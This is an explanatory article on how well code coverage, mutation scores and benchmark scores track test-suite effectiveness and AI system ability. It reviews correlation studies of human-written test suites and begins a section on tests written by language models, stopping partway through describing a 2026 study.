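# How well test coverage and other proxy metrics track quality, and what this implies for AI benchmark scores

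## What code coverage and benchmark scores measure

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a quality that is hard to measure, called the target quality. Software testers want to know how well a test suite (a collection of tests run against a program) detects faults, which is called its effectiveness. They have long relied on a proxy, usually code coverage, which is the share of the program's parts, such as statements or branches, that the suite executes. AI developers similarly use the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule, as a proxy for how able and useful a system is outside the test.

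Code coverage and benchmark scores both stand in for a quality that depends on things nobody has. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath argued in *Coverage and Its Discontents* (2014) that the only obvious way to tell whether a test suite detects enough faults is to have a list of every fault in the program, and anyone with such a list could skip the testing. Counting the faults found so far is little help once every test passes, because the suite may be weak or the code may be good. Coverage still gives a number at that point, which is a large part of its appeal. Testers also have too many possible inputs to try them all. Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili, in *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, describe choosing test data as picking a small, finite set to represent a potentially infinite one. Developers of a language model likewise test it on hundreds or thousands of existing tasks, because most of the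 tasks people will bring to it next year do not exist yet.

### A discount with a fault in it

Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off any order that comes to 100 or more. The programmer writes "more than 100" by mistake:

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The programmer then writes two tests, and both pass. One checks that the price for an order of 50 is 50, and the other checks that the price for an order of 200 is 180.

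Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the test suite runs. This function has three: a comparison and two returns. The order of 50 runs the comparison and one return, and the order of 200 runs the other return, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage, which many authors call decision coverage, is the share of outcomes that the suite produces at the program's decision points. The function's one decision comes out both true and false in these tests, so branch coverage is also 100%. Yet a customer whose order is exactly 100 pays 100 instead of 90. A third test, with an order of 100 and an expected price of 90, exposes the fault but leaves both coverage figures at 100%.

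Full branch coverage can still leave part of a decision untested. Suppose the shop also gives the discount to anyone with a loyalty card, so the decision becomes "total > 100 or has_card". Tests with orders of 50 and 200, both without a card, cover both branches, but they would still pass if someone deleted "or has_card". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter measure that also checks each condition, meaning each simple true-or-false part of a decision. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the definition used in aviation: the tests must invoke every entry and exit point, produce every outcome of every decision and every condition, and show that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own. For the shop, adding a test with an order of 50 and a card meets these requirements. Some studies,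 including *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), report a closely related measure called modified condition coverage.

MC/DC is attractive because it requires relatively few tests. In its usual form, it needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software with decisions of 36 conditions and more. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests. American aviation authorities expect it for the most critical airborne software, and NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical components. Requiring a figure exposes it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful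 once it becomes a target. Measuring MC/DC used to take specialist tools, but the two main open-source C compilers now support it, Clang since 2023 and GCC since 2024, according to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025).

None of this catches the shop's original fault. Hayhurst and colleagues give almost the same example. If the requirement is "x ≤ 5000", tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program with a cut-off of 500 would also pass them. They advise testing every comparison just below the cut-off, exactly on it and just above it, which is one more test than the coverage criterion requires.

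### Mutants

Another way to grade a test suite is to plant faults in a program and count how many the suite detects. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small artificial fault, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

Suppose the faulty discount function has five mutants. The first reverses the comparison, the second always gives the discount, and the third never does. The tests at 50 and 200 detect all three. They miss the fourth, which changes ">" to ">=", and the fifth, which moves the cut-off to 150. The suite therefore has a mutation score of 60%, although its coverage is 100%. The fourth mutant is the program the shop wanted. To find out why the tests missed it, a tester has to try an order of exactly 100 and decide what the price should be, which reveals the real fault.

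Once the fault is repaired and the third test added, the suite detects all five corresponding mutants. A sixth, with the cut-off at 90, would still survive until somebody tested an order of 99. A mutation score therefore depends on which mutants the tool makes. It also depends on how testers handle equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, so no test can detect them. Strictly, equivalent mutants should not count towards the score, but no algorithm can recognise them all.

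Mutation score is itself a proxy for the detection of real faults, meaning bugs that developers made and later fixed. Groce and colleagues objected in 2014 that researchers were validating coverage against mutants when nobody had properly validated the mutants. They also suspected a built-in bias, because tools spread mutants evenly over a program, roughly as coverage counts its statements, while real faults follow no such pattern. However, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study at Google, reports strong evidence that tests which detect mutants would also detect real faults that matter in practice.

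### What it takes to detect a fault

Ayad and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in the source code, an error is a wrong state of the program while it runs, and a failure is a wrong output. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) adapts a standard model in which four conditions must hold for a test to detect a fault. The test has to reach the faulty code, the fault has to disturb the program's state, the error has to travel to somewhere the test can observe it, and the test's oracle, which decides whether the output is correct, has to examine the wrong value.

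| Test of the faulty function | Reaches the fault | Disturbs the state | Error gets to the output | Oracle reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 50, expects 50 | yes | no | no | no |
| Order of 200, expects 180 | yes | no | no | no |
| Order of 100, expects 90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of 100, no assertion | yes | yes | yes | no |

At 50 and 200, "more than 100" and "100 or more" give the same answer, so the fault has no effect. At 100, the comparison is false when it should be true, so the function returns the wrong price. Even this error could go undetected in a larger program, for example if a fixed-price voucher replaced the result before the test checked it.

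Coverage depends only on the first column. A suite with every assertion deleted still runs every statement and branch, so its coverage stays at 100%, but it never detects this fault. Real suites contain tests that check nothing. In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2011) found one in Jaxen, a Java library. It runs a parser on a list of inputs and achieves 83% statement coverage of the parser, but it checks none of the results, so it would pass even if they were wrong.

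Tests with their assertions removed still detect some faults, because many faults crash the program and a crash fails the test. When Schuler and Zeller removed three quarters of the assertions from seven projects, mutation scores fell by only 14% on average. The fault in the discount function never causes a crash, so tests without assertions would miss it.

In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) examined whether tests fail when the code they cover behaves differently. In eleven open-source Java projects, they took each branch outcome that the tests covered, forced the program to go the other way, and reran the tests that reached it. For 18% of the covered outcomes (5,999 of 32,944), the program took a different path and no test failed. Even among methods with every outcome covered, a third had at least one such gap. In one method that builds a text description, the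 tests covered all eight outcomes, but seven could be flipped without any test failing, because the assertions checked only that the text existed and began with a certain prefix.

The 18% overstates the weakness somewhat. Rahman and colleagues inspected 22 of these outcomes and judged that eight made no difference to the result that mattered. Eleven needed a different input, just as the discount tests need an order of 100, and only two were clear cases of a visible difference that no assertion checked. Vera-Pérez and colleagues made a cruder change, deleting the whole body of a method, and found a different balance of causes. In 63% of the 312 cases they collected where no test failed, the deletion had still disturbed the program's state under the existing tests. Those deletions went undetected because the error never surfaced or because the oracle did not check it. Missing assertions are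 therefore one of several causes of undetected faults, and a coverage report does not distinguish between them.

Coverage can only show where tests cannot detect faults, which is in code they never run. Groce and colleagues compare two famous security bugs. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line made the program skip a signature check, and a coverage report would have shown that no test executed that check. In Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, the program copied as many bytes of memory as anyone on the network requested. Tests could run every line of that code without failing, and a suite able to expose the bug would probably have had the same coverage as one that could not.

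### The anatomy of a benchmark score

Unlike coverage, which measures a test suite, a benchmark score measures the system taking the test. It is the average result on a sample of tasks, graded according to a rule. If the grader accepts the system's answers on 80 out of 100 tasks, the score is 80%. Because a benchmark includes an oracle, a way to judge whether an answer is correct, its score is much closer than coverage to the target quality. The score can still differ from the system's ability in two ways.

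Call the score *S*. Let *Q* be the share of the same tasks that the system really did correctly, as an ideal judge would rule, and let *A* be the share that it would do correctly among all the tasks people want it for. Then

*S* − *A* = (*S* − *Q*) + (*Q* − *A*).

The first bracket is the error from the grader, and the second is the error from the sample. In an invented example, suppose careful review of those 100 answers shows that 8 of the accepted ones were wrong and 3 of the rejected ones were right. *Q* is then 75%. If the system succeeds on 60% of its users' own tasks, the score is 20 points too high, with 5 points due to the grader and 15 to the sample.

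For coding tasks, the grader is often a test suite. If an AI model is asked to write the discount function and graded with the tests at 50 and 200, it gets full marks even if it wrongly writes "more than 100". A wrong answer has to pass through the same four steps before the grader can reject it. Graders also reject correct answers, for instance when a test requires an error message to have wording that the task never specified.

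A benchmark's sample of tasks can mislead through chance or bias. For a score *p* on *n* independently drawn tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a score of 70% on 500 tasks has a margin of about plus or minus four percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Adding tasks shrinks that margin but does not reduce bias, which arises when the benchmark's tasks differ in kind from the ones of interest. Tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to grade by machine are convenient to collect, but much real work is none of these. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, is also a source of bias because it makes the sample easier for that model than new tasks of the same sort. The degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure is called construct validity.

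### Three correlation coefficients

Researchers check how well a proxy tracks its target by measuring both on many test suites or AI models and computing a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the two rise and fall together. Three versions are common. Pearson's coefficient measures how near the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation done on ranks instead of values, so only the order counts. Kendall's is the share of all pairs of cases that the two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

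The choice of correlation coefficient can change the result considerably. Suppose four test suites with coverage of 50, 60, 70 and 80% detect 10, 12, 90 and 20 faults respectively. In five of the six possible pairs, the suite with higher coverage detects more faults, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.67. Spearman's is 0.80, but Pearson's is only 0.36 because the suite that detects 90 faults lies far from any straight line that fits the other three.

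Kendall's τ is the easiest correlation coefficient to interpret. Groce and colleagues explain that a value of 0.30 means the suite with higher coverage is about twice as likely to be better at detecting faults as it is to be worse. They call that a moderate correlation. Inozemtseva and Holmes, whose own estimates for coverage include values as low as −0.35 and as high as 0.95, call anything under 0.4 low. Two papers that use the same adjective may therefore be describing quite different numbers.

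## Correlation studies of human-written test suites

Two papers accepted by the same software engineering conference in 2014 seem to contradict each other. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that code coverage is a poor guide to a test suite's effectiveness, while Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, found that statement coverage predicts it well. Both teams measured effectiveness by mutation score. Another pair of papers then reached conflicting conclusions about whether mutation score tracks the detection of real faults.

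Much of the disagreement is about suite size. A suite with more tests usually covers more code and detects more mutants and real faults, so these measures rise together. Researchers tend to find weak correlations when they hold the number of tests fixed and strong ones when they let it vary.

### 31,000 random suites

Inozemtseva and Holmes began by surveying twelve earlier studies. Eight had reported some link between coverage and effectiveness that did not depend on suite size, but they differed on its strength and shape. Most of the studies had used programs of fewer than 6,000 lines, and many had looked only at suites that fully satisfied a coverage criterion, which few real suites do.

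For their own study they chose five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines: Apache POI (which handles Microsoft Office documents), the Closure JavaScript compiler, the HSQLDB database, the JFreeChart charting library and the Joda Time date library. Each came with a test suite that its developers had written. From each suite they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size, using sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests as far as the suite allowed, for a total of 31,000 subsets. They measured the statement, decision and modified condition coverage of each subset and ran it against the program's mutants, which numbered between 9,552 and 50,302 per program.

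There were too many mutants to check for equivalence by hand, so the study counted a mutant as equivalent if the developers' full suite missed it, which is common practice in this kind of research. In Apache POI this removed 35% of the mutants, and some of those were probably detectable faults that the developers had no test for.

They then gave every suite two mutation scores. The raw score is the ordinary mutation score, with equivalent mutants left out. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite runs, and is the share of those that it detects. The two are linked:

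raw score = (share of mutants in code the suite runs) × (normalised score)

In an example from the paper, suite A has 50% coverage and detects 80% of the mutants it covers, while suite B has 60% coverage and detects 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly across the code, A's raw score is 40% and B's is 42%. B scores higher because it covers more code, even though A tests the code it covers more thoroughly.

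The share of mutants in code the suite runs is nearly the same measure as coverage, so some correlation between coverage and the raw score is built in, much as Groce and colleagues suspected of mutants in general. The normalised score removes that share, so it is a harder test of whether coverage is related to the quality of the tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes pooled suites of all sizes and found these Kendall correlations with coverage. The table gives a range where the figures differed among the three kinds of coverage.

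| Program | Tests in full suite | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Closure | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| HSQLDB | 628 | 0.79 to 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 1,764 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Joda Time | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB is the exception. As its suites' coverage rose, they detected more mutants in total but a smaller share of the mutants they covered. The paper's explanation is that the higher-coverage suites contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it. HSQLDB is also unusual in that its full suite runs only 27% of the program's statements yet detected 99.6% of the mutants. Almost all the mutants must therefore lie in that 27%, which may partly explain the −0.35 correlation.

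The number of tests also predicted effectiveness well, with a correlation with the normalised score of between 0.51 and 0.98. To separate coverage from size, Inozemtseva and Holmes recomputed the correlations among suites with the same number of tests, and all of them fell. For Joda Time they dropped from between 0.80 and 0.85 to about zero, so among random suites of 300 tests, those with relatively high coverage were no better than those with less. Closure's correlation with the normalised score also vanished. Apache POI retained the strongest correlations, between 0.46 and 0.85 with the raw score. Across the five programs, coverage at a fixed suite size had a moderate correlation with the raw score and a low one with the normalised score.

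Statement, decision and modified condition coverage ranked the suites in nearly the same order, with Kendall correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between them, so the more demanding measures added little information beyond statement coverage.

Based on these results, they argued that developers should not use a fixed coverage figure as a quality target, because high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. They suggested mutation score as a possible replacement. Low coverage may still be a sign of an inadequate suite, and a coverage report is useful for finding code that needs more tests. A 2026 replication examined the same question using tests written by language models.

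Inozemtseva and Holmes also applied the argument to aviation, suggesting that requiring full MC/DC may raise costs without improving quality. Their data support this claim much less well. Random subsets of a suite rarely have very high coverage, and even the developers' full suites reached only 9 to 70% modified condition coverage. Several earlier studies had found that effectiveness rises most steeply in the last 10 or 20 percentage points of coverage, which these suites almost never reached. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledged the gap, but replied that a relationship that appears only above 90% coverage is of no use to most developers. That is fair for most developers, but those who write flight-control software have to reach 100%.

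### One suite per project

Developers usually have one test suite and want to know whether it needs more work, while a researcher may want to find the best of a thousand suites for one program. Gopinath and colleagues started from the developer's problem, so they compared projects with one another, using each project's own suite as a single data point.

"Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers" began with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had any tests. Many of those would not build, had failing tests or ran past a one-hour limit, which left 232 with usable figures for both statement coverage and mutation score. These were mostly small programs, with a median length of under 700 lines, whereas the smallest of the five programs in "Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" had 80,000.

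Statement coverage had the highest Kendall correlation with mutation score, at 0.82. The correlation was 0.77 for branch coverage, 0.74 for block coverage (the share of uninterrupted runs of statements that the tests execute) and 0.67 for path coverage. Statement coverage also had the highest correlation for suites generated by Randoop, a random test generator, but it was only 0.54.

The paper's main result is an R² of 0.94 for statement coverage. R² normally gives the share of an outcome's variation around its average that a model accounts for. Gopinath and colleagues forced their line through zero, which is reasonable because a suite that runs no code detects no faults, but R² for such a line is based on variation around zero instead. This can make the fit look much better than it is. For example, if three suites have coverage of 80, 90 and 100% and mutation scores of 80, 70 and 80%, the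 correlation between the two measures is zero, but a line through the origin has an R² of 0.99.

Kendall's coefficient does not have this problem. Among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, it fell from 0.82 to 0.46, while R² rose slightly to 0.95. Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.82 means that the project with higher coverage also had the higher mutation score in about 91% of pairs, compared with about 73% at 0.46. Coverage was good at distinguishing badly tested projects from well tested ones, but much worse at ranking the well tested ones.

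Gopinath and colleagues offered a small model to explain why statement coverage, the simplest measure, best predicted mutation score. Suppose a program has *n* statements, each statement produces *k* mutants, and a suite detects every mutant in the statements it runs. A suite with statement coverage *c* then detects *nck* of the *nk* mutants, so its mutation score is *c*. In this model, branch coverage does worse because it gives a one-statement branch the same weight as a ten-statement branch, which has more mutants. The number of mutants in a project did rise almost in proportion to its number of statements, as the model assumes. But the model does not explain why statement coverage also predicted path coverage slightly better than branch coverage did.

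Under the same model, the correlation is so high because this study uses raw mutation scores, which include the effect of reaching more code. Inozemtseva and Holmes found raw-score correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 when they ignored suite size, and 0.82 is within that range. The two papers therefore agree where they measured roughly the same thing. They differ on whether to hold suite size fixed and whether to give a suite credit for reaching more code.

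Gopinath and colleagues reported that adding size to their statement coverage model did not improve its predictions. Inozemtseva and Holmes objected that coverage was already in the model, and that when two predictors overlap heavily, the one added later looks useless whether or not it matters. The same objection applies to a study that controls for size first and then measures what coverage adds.

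### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

All of these results depend on mutation score being a fair measure of effectiveness. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested that assumption on bugs that developers had fixed. They searched the histories of five Java programs and found 1,179 changes that looked like bug fixes. In 357 cases they could reproduce the fault and separate its fix from any unrelated changes. Most later studies of this question use the resulting collection, Defects4J.

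Each fix came with at least one test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. Just and colleagues built 480 pairs of test suites that differed only in that one suite had this extra test, or a strengthened version of an existing test. If mutants behave like real faults, the suite that detects the real fault should also detect more mutants.

Mutation score rose in 362 of the 480 pairs of test suites (75%) when a test that exposed a real bug was added. Statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%), so for more than half of these tests, a developer watching coverage would have seen no benefit. Mutation score rose in 153 of the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, but the change was usually tiny. Tests that left coverage unchanged detected two additional mutants on average, compared with 28 for tests that raised it.

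For 95 of the 357 faults, the revealing tests detected no extra mutants. Just and colleagues examined each of these faults and judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, such as a call that looked for the first full stop in a name instead of the last. The other 63, about 17% of all the faults, had no obvious counterpart among mutants. More than half of those were wrong algorithms, which no single small edit resembles. Another was a program that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. When both numbers are tiny, the computer can round their product to zero although neither of them is.

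One or two tests per fault are too few to measure a correlation, so for this analysis Just and colleagues used 35,141 suites from three test generators. For most faults, mutation score correlated moderately to strongly with detecting the fault, and in four of the five programs this correlation was significantly stronger than the one for statement coverage. To control for coverage, they compared suites using only the mutants that both suites executed. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores. They did not control for the number of tests, because each tool had run for a limited time instead of generating a set number of tests.

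Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, considered this a serious omission. They studied 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with many generated ones. They then drew 10,000 random suites ranging in size from 0 to 20% of the pool, and another 10,000 at each of twenty fixed sizes from 2.5% to 50%.

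When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and detection of the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75, similar to what Just and colleagues had found. When size was held fixed, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that suite size was a confounder, a common cause that raised both mutation score and fault detection without either affecting the other. If they are right, mutants are a doubtful substitute for real faults in experiments.

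Another result in the same paper is more favorable to mutation scores. At each fixed size, the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores were more likely to detect the fault than all suites of that size, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. The improvement was statistically significant for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. A 46-point better chance of detecting a bug clearly matters, even though a correlation near 0.1 sounds negligible.

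Part of the explanation is that most mutants are unrelated to any given bug. Papadakis and colleagues compared each mutant with each bug by the tests that detected them, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same tests. Half of the bugs had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5. A mutation score averages over all mutants, so the few that resemble the bug have little influence on it.

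### Whether to hold suite size fixed

By August 2020 the four papers had more than 800 citations, many of them from papers that did not mention the contradictions. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, set out to resolve the contradictions. The eight authors included Gopinath, Holmes and Just, so three of the four disputed papers had an author on the team. No one from Papadakis's group was on the team, but the group discussed its work with them and shared its data.

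They first objected to calling size a confounder. The correlation would drop when size is fixed if size caused both high scores and fault detection, but other causes would produce the same drop, and a researcher cannot tell them apart from correlations alone. Suppose the developer of the shop's discount function notices from a coverage report that no test uses a loyalty card, writes one and finds a bug. Coverage, suite size and fault detection all go up, and the search for uncovered code caused all three. Here size is a mediator, a step on the way from cause to effect. Comparing only suites of equal size would then remove some of the benefit of looking at coverage and attribute it to the number of tests.

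Coverage and size are also so closely related that fixing one leaves little variation in the other to correlate with fault detection. If they were perfectly correlated, there would be none. Chen and colleagues therefore think the question of which one "explains" fault detection is badly posed. They recommend regression models that show how much coverage adds to a prediction already based on size.

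The study by Just and colleagues shows that generating many tests is not enough to detect faults. JCrasher, a tool that only tries to make programs crash, produced suites averaging about 48,000 tests, and 0.6% of the suites detected the real fault. EvoSuite, which generates tests to meet coverage or mutation goals and records the program's expected behaviour, produced suites averaging 68 tests, and 22% of the suites detected the fault.

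Another objection is that nobody would make the random suites of equal size used to measure these correlations. Developers write tests to try out a new feature, reproduce a bug or reach untested code, and the number of tests is a by-product. That number also depends on style, since one programmer may put into a single test method what another spreads over ten. Just and colleagues found that developers who had discovered a bug were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. Test generators do not draw tests at random either, because most of them build each new test on the results of earlier ones. Random suites of equal size also tend to have similar coverage, and a narrow range weakens a correlation.

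This objection applies to Inozemtseva and Holmes as much as to Papadakis and colleagues, but it does not make their calculations wrong. Researchers who compare test generators often have suites for the same program and want to know whether coverage can rank those suites fairly. Comparing suites of equal size helps answer that question, though suites from real generators would be better for this than randomly drawn ones.

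### The ceiling on a correlation with a yes/no outcome

The most technical part of the reply concerns only real faults. A suite either detects a given fault or misses it, so the outcome has two values, while a mutation score can take many. Plotted against each other, the two cannot form a sloping line, so Pearson's coefficient stays below 1 even if every suite above some mutation score detects the fault and every suite below it does not.

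How far below depends on how often suites detect the fault. If they do so with probability *p*, and mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

*r*ₘₐₓ = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. When half of the suites detect the fault, the ceiling is about 0.80. When 10% or 90% of them do, it is 0.58. It sinks towards zero as detection becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. The usual rules of thumb for calling a correlation weak or strong assume that it could have reached 1.

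In a study of random suites, *p* follows from simple counting. Let the pool hold *N* tests, of which *K* detect the fault, and let each suite contain *n* of them. The chance of drawing at least one fault-detecting test is

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If *n* is larger than *N* − *K*, the suite has to include a fault-detecting test and *p* is 1.

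Chen and colleagues analyzed Closure-100, a bug in the Closure compiler. The pool from Papadakis and colleagues has 6,068 tests for it, 23 of which detect the fault. A suite containing 10% of the pool, or 607 tests, has about a 90% chance of leaving out any given one of the 23, and roughly a 0.9²³, or 0.09, chance of leaving out all of them. The suite therefore detects the fault with probability 0.91, whatever its mutation score, and the correlation between mutation score and fault detection cannot exceed about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31.

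Applying the two formulas to the other suite sizes they reported gives the following picture.

| Suite size (share of pool) | Chance of detecting the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation | Observed as share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 59% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 15% | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 55% |

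The observed correlation falls by nearly three quarters from the smallest suites to the largest, but it hardly changes as a share of the maximum possible correlation. Someone who looked only at the largest suites would call mutation score almost useless for this bug. Chen and colleagues warn against dividing by the maximum as a general remedy, because its exact value depends on how the scores are distributed and the corrected figure has no statistical guarantees. The table still fairly illustrates how much of the fall comes from the lower maximum.

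Closure-100 is not unusual. When suites contained 10% of the pool, the ceiling on the correlation was below 0.1 for 15% of the 231 faults. In one case, 42% of the tests in the pool detect a JFreeChart bug, so practically every random suite detects it and the correlation comes out as zero. An average over many faults mixes such cases with others where a high correlation was possible.

One bug in the Commons Lang library, which only one test in the pool detects, goes against the idea that suite size is a confounder. If size were creating the correlation, fixing size should have lowered it. Instead, the correlation was 0.39 when size varied and between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was fixed. This is because the maximum possible correlation for a fault that only one test detects is highest when suites contain half of the pool, and most of the suites of varying size were far smaller.

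This argument applies to Papadakis and colleagues, and also to Just and colleagues, whose correlations may be too low for the same reason. It does not apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, because their outcome was a share of thousands of mutants rather than a yes-or-no result, so the fall in Joda Time's correlation to zero needs another explanation. A low ceiling also does not show that the underlying relationship is strong. For Closure-100, the correlation for mutation score was a little over half of the maximum possible, which suggests that mutation score is a useful but imperfect guide.

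### Tests chosen by coverage, by mutants and at random

Chen and colleagues then asked the more practical question of whether tests picked for what they add detect more faults than the same number of tests picked at random. They used the developers' own tests for the 231 Java faults. For coverage, they went through the tests in random order and kept each one that ran code not run by the tests already kept, until no remaining test added coverage. For mutation, they did the same with newly detected mutants. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and, at every step, compared the result with a random suite of equal size. This accounts for suite size without requiring a target size.

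Selecting tests by coverage and selecting them by mutants both beat random selection on average. For the same number of tests, coverage did as well as mutants or better until no remaining test could add coverage. Coverage reached that limit much sooner, because a suite can run all the code long before it detects all the mutants. To see whether mutants helped only by making suites larger, Chen and colleagues compared switching to mutants at that point with restarting coverage-based selection from scratch and adding the new tests to the old. Switching to mutants detected more faults. Of all the strategies they tried, using coverage first and then mutants had the best chance of detecting the fault at every suite size. Google's mutation testing works in a similar way, although the company chose this approach for practical reasons.

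Andrews, Briand and colleagues had already found evidence for this in 2006, in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*. They studied a C program of more than 5,000 lines with known real faults, and compared test suites built to reach given levels of coverage with random suites. The coverage-based suites detected more faults, and the gap widened with suite size towards a maximum of about 30%. Coverage still mattered after they allowed for the number of tests. It mattered most for faults that were hard to detect, where the gains came mainly at very high levels of coverage. Random subsets like those of Inozemtseva and Holmes would not have shown most of that effect.

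Every pool in the study by Chen and colleagues contains a test that exposes the fault, usually because a developer wrote one after finding the bug. The results therefore show that coverage and mutants are good at picking such a test out of a pool, but not whether a programmer trying to raise coverage would think of writing it. Selection by coverage would also miss the order of exactly 100 that exposes the discount function's fault if tests at 50 and 200 had already been chosen.

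### What survives of each claim

Inozemtseva and Holmes's practical warning that coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a suite checks the code it runs holds up well. HSQLDB's negative correlation appeared with suites of every size included, so it does not depend on the disputed step of holding size fixed. Their claim that larger suites largely explain the apparent relationship in many cases is much weaker, because correlations at a fixed size cannot establish it. Their case against coverage targets is plausible but indirect, because the study used random subsets of tests, which cannot show how programmers behave when they are trying to reach a target.

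The result from Gopinath and colleagues is still useful for rough comparisons. If one project's tests cover 30% of its statements and another's cover 80%, the second project's tests very probably detect more faults, mainly because they reach more of the program. Coverage is a much poorer guide when the two figures are 85% and 95%, and a developer would learn more by reading the tests.

The two papers on mutants conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Just and colleagues were right that a test that detects a real fault often raises the mutation score without raising coverage, although about one fault in six has no mutant like it. Papadakis and colleagues showed that the mutation score is imprecise because so few mutants resemble any given bug, though they did not establish that suite size produces the correlation. Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this imprecision. It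 uses the most relevant mutant for each real fault and calculates what share of the tests that detect the mutant also detect the fault.

In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues took test suites that detected a real fault and cut each one down to the tests needed to keep its current score, as a team might do to save running time. Most of the smaller suites still detected the fault when the mutation score was kept constant, but fault detection dropped substantially when only coverage was. A developer relying on coverage alone would have missed this loss, because the coverage report would have been the same before and after the cut.

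## Coverage and mutation scores of tests written by language models

Developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to write tests, and researchers have built benchmarks to compare how well the models do this. Most of these benchmarks score a model by the coverage its tests reach. Researchers can check how well this score tracks the tests' ability to find bugs by running the same tests on programs with known bugs.

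In *TestGenEval*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) ask a model to write a complete test file for each of 1,210 source files from 11 Python projects, and report both coverage and mutation score. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, covered 35.2% of the lines and detected 18.8% of the mutants. Jain and colleagues added mutation score because they considered it harder to game than coverage and far more closely correlated with bug detection. However, one of the two papers they cited for this, by Papadakis and colleagues, had found that mutation score correlates only weakly with bug detection among test suites of equal size.

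*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. Fourteen models wrote tests for 3,642 functions inside real projects, and the tests often ran the target function only by accident. In one case the target was a sorting helper, but the model's test called a different function that used the helper. Line coverage counts this the same as a direct call, so the paper also reports how often a test calls the target by name.

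Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, reviewed 16 evaluations of LLM test writing. Fifteen reported coverage, five reported mutation score and four counted real bugs detected. Only one gave the models code that might contain a bug. Zhao and colleagues trace this to older test generators such as EvoSuite, which assume that the program is correct and write tests that record what it does. Coverage and mutation score were the obvious things to measure when there was no bug to find. A language model can sometimes work out what a function is supposed to do from its name or documentation, so it could in principle also write tests that check for the intended behavior.

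### 8,268 test suites

Zhao and colleagues set out to repeat the studies by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Papadakis and colleagues on tests written by language models. They took 318 methods (Java's name for functions) from the current version of Defects4J, which has a buggy and a fixed version of each. They used 11 models from six developers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the buggy version of every method and another from the fixed version, giving 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests.

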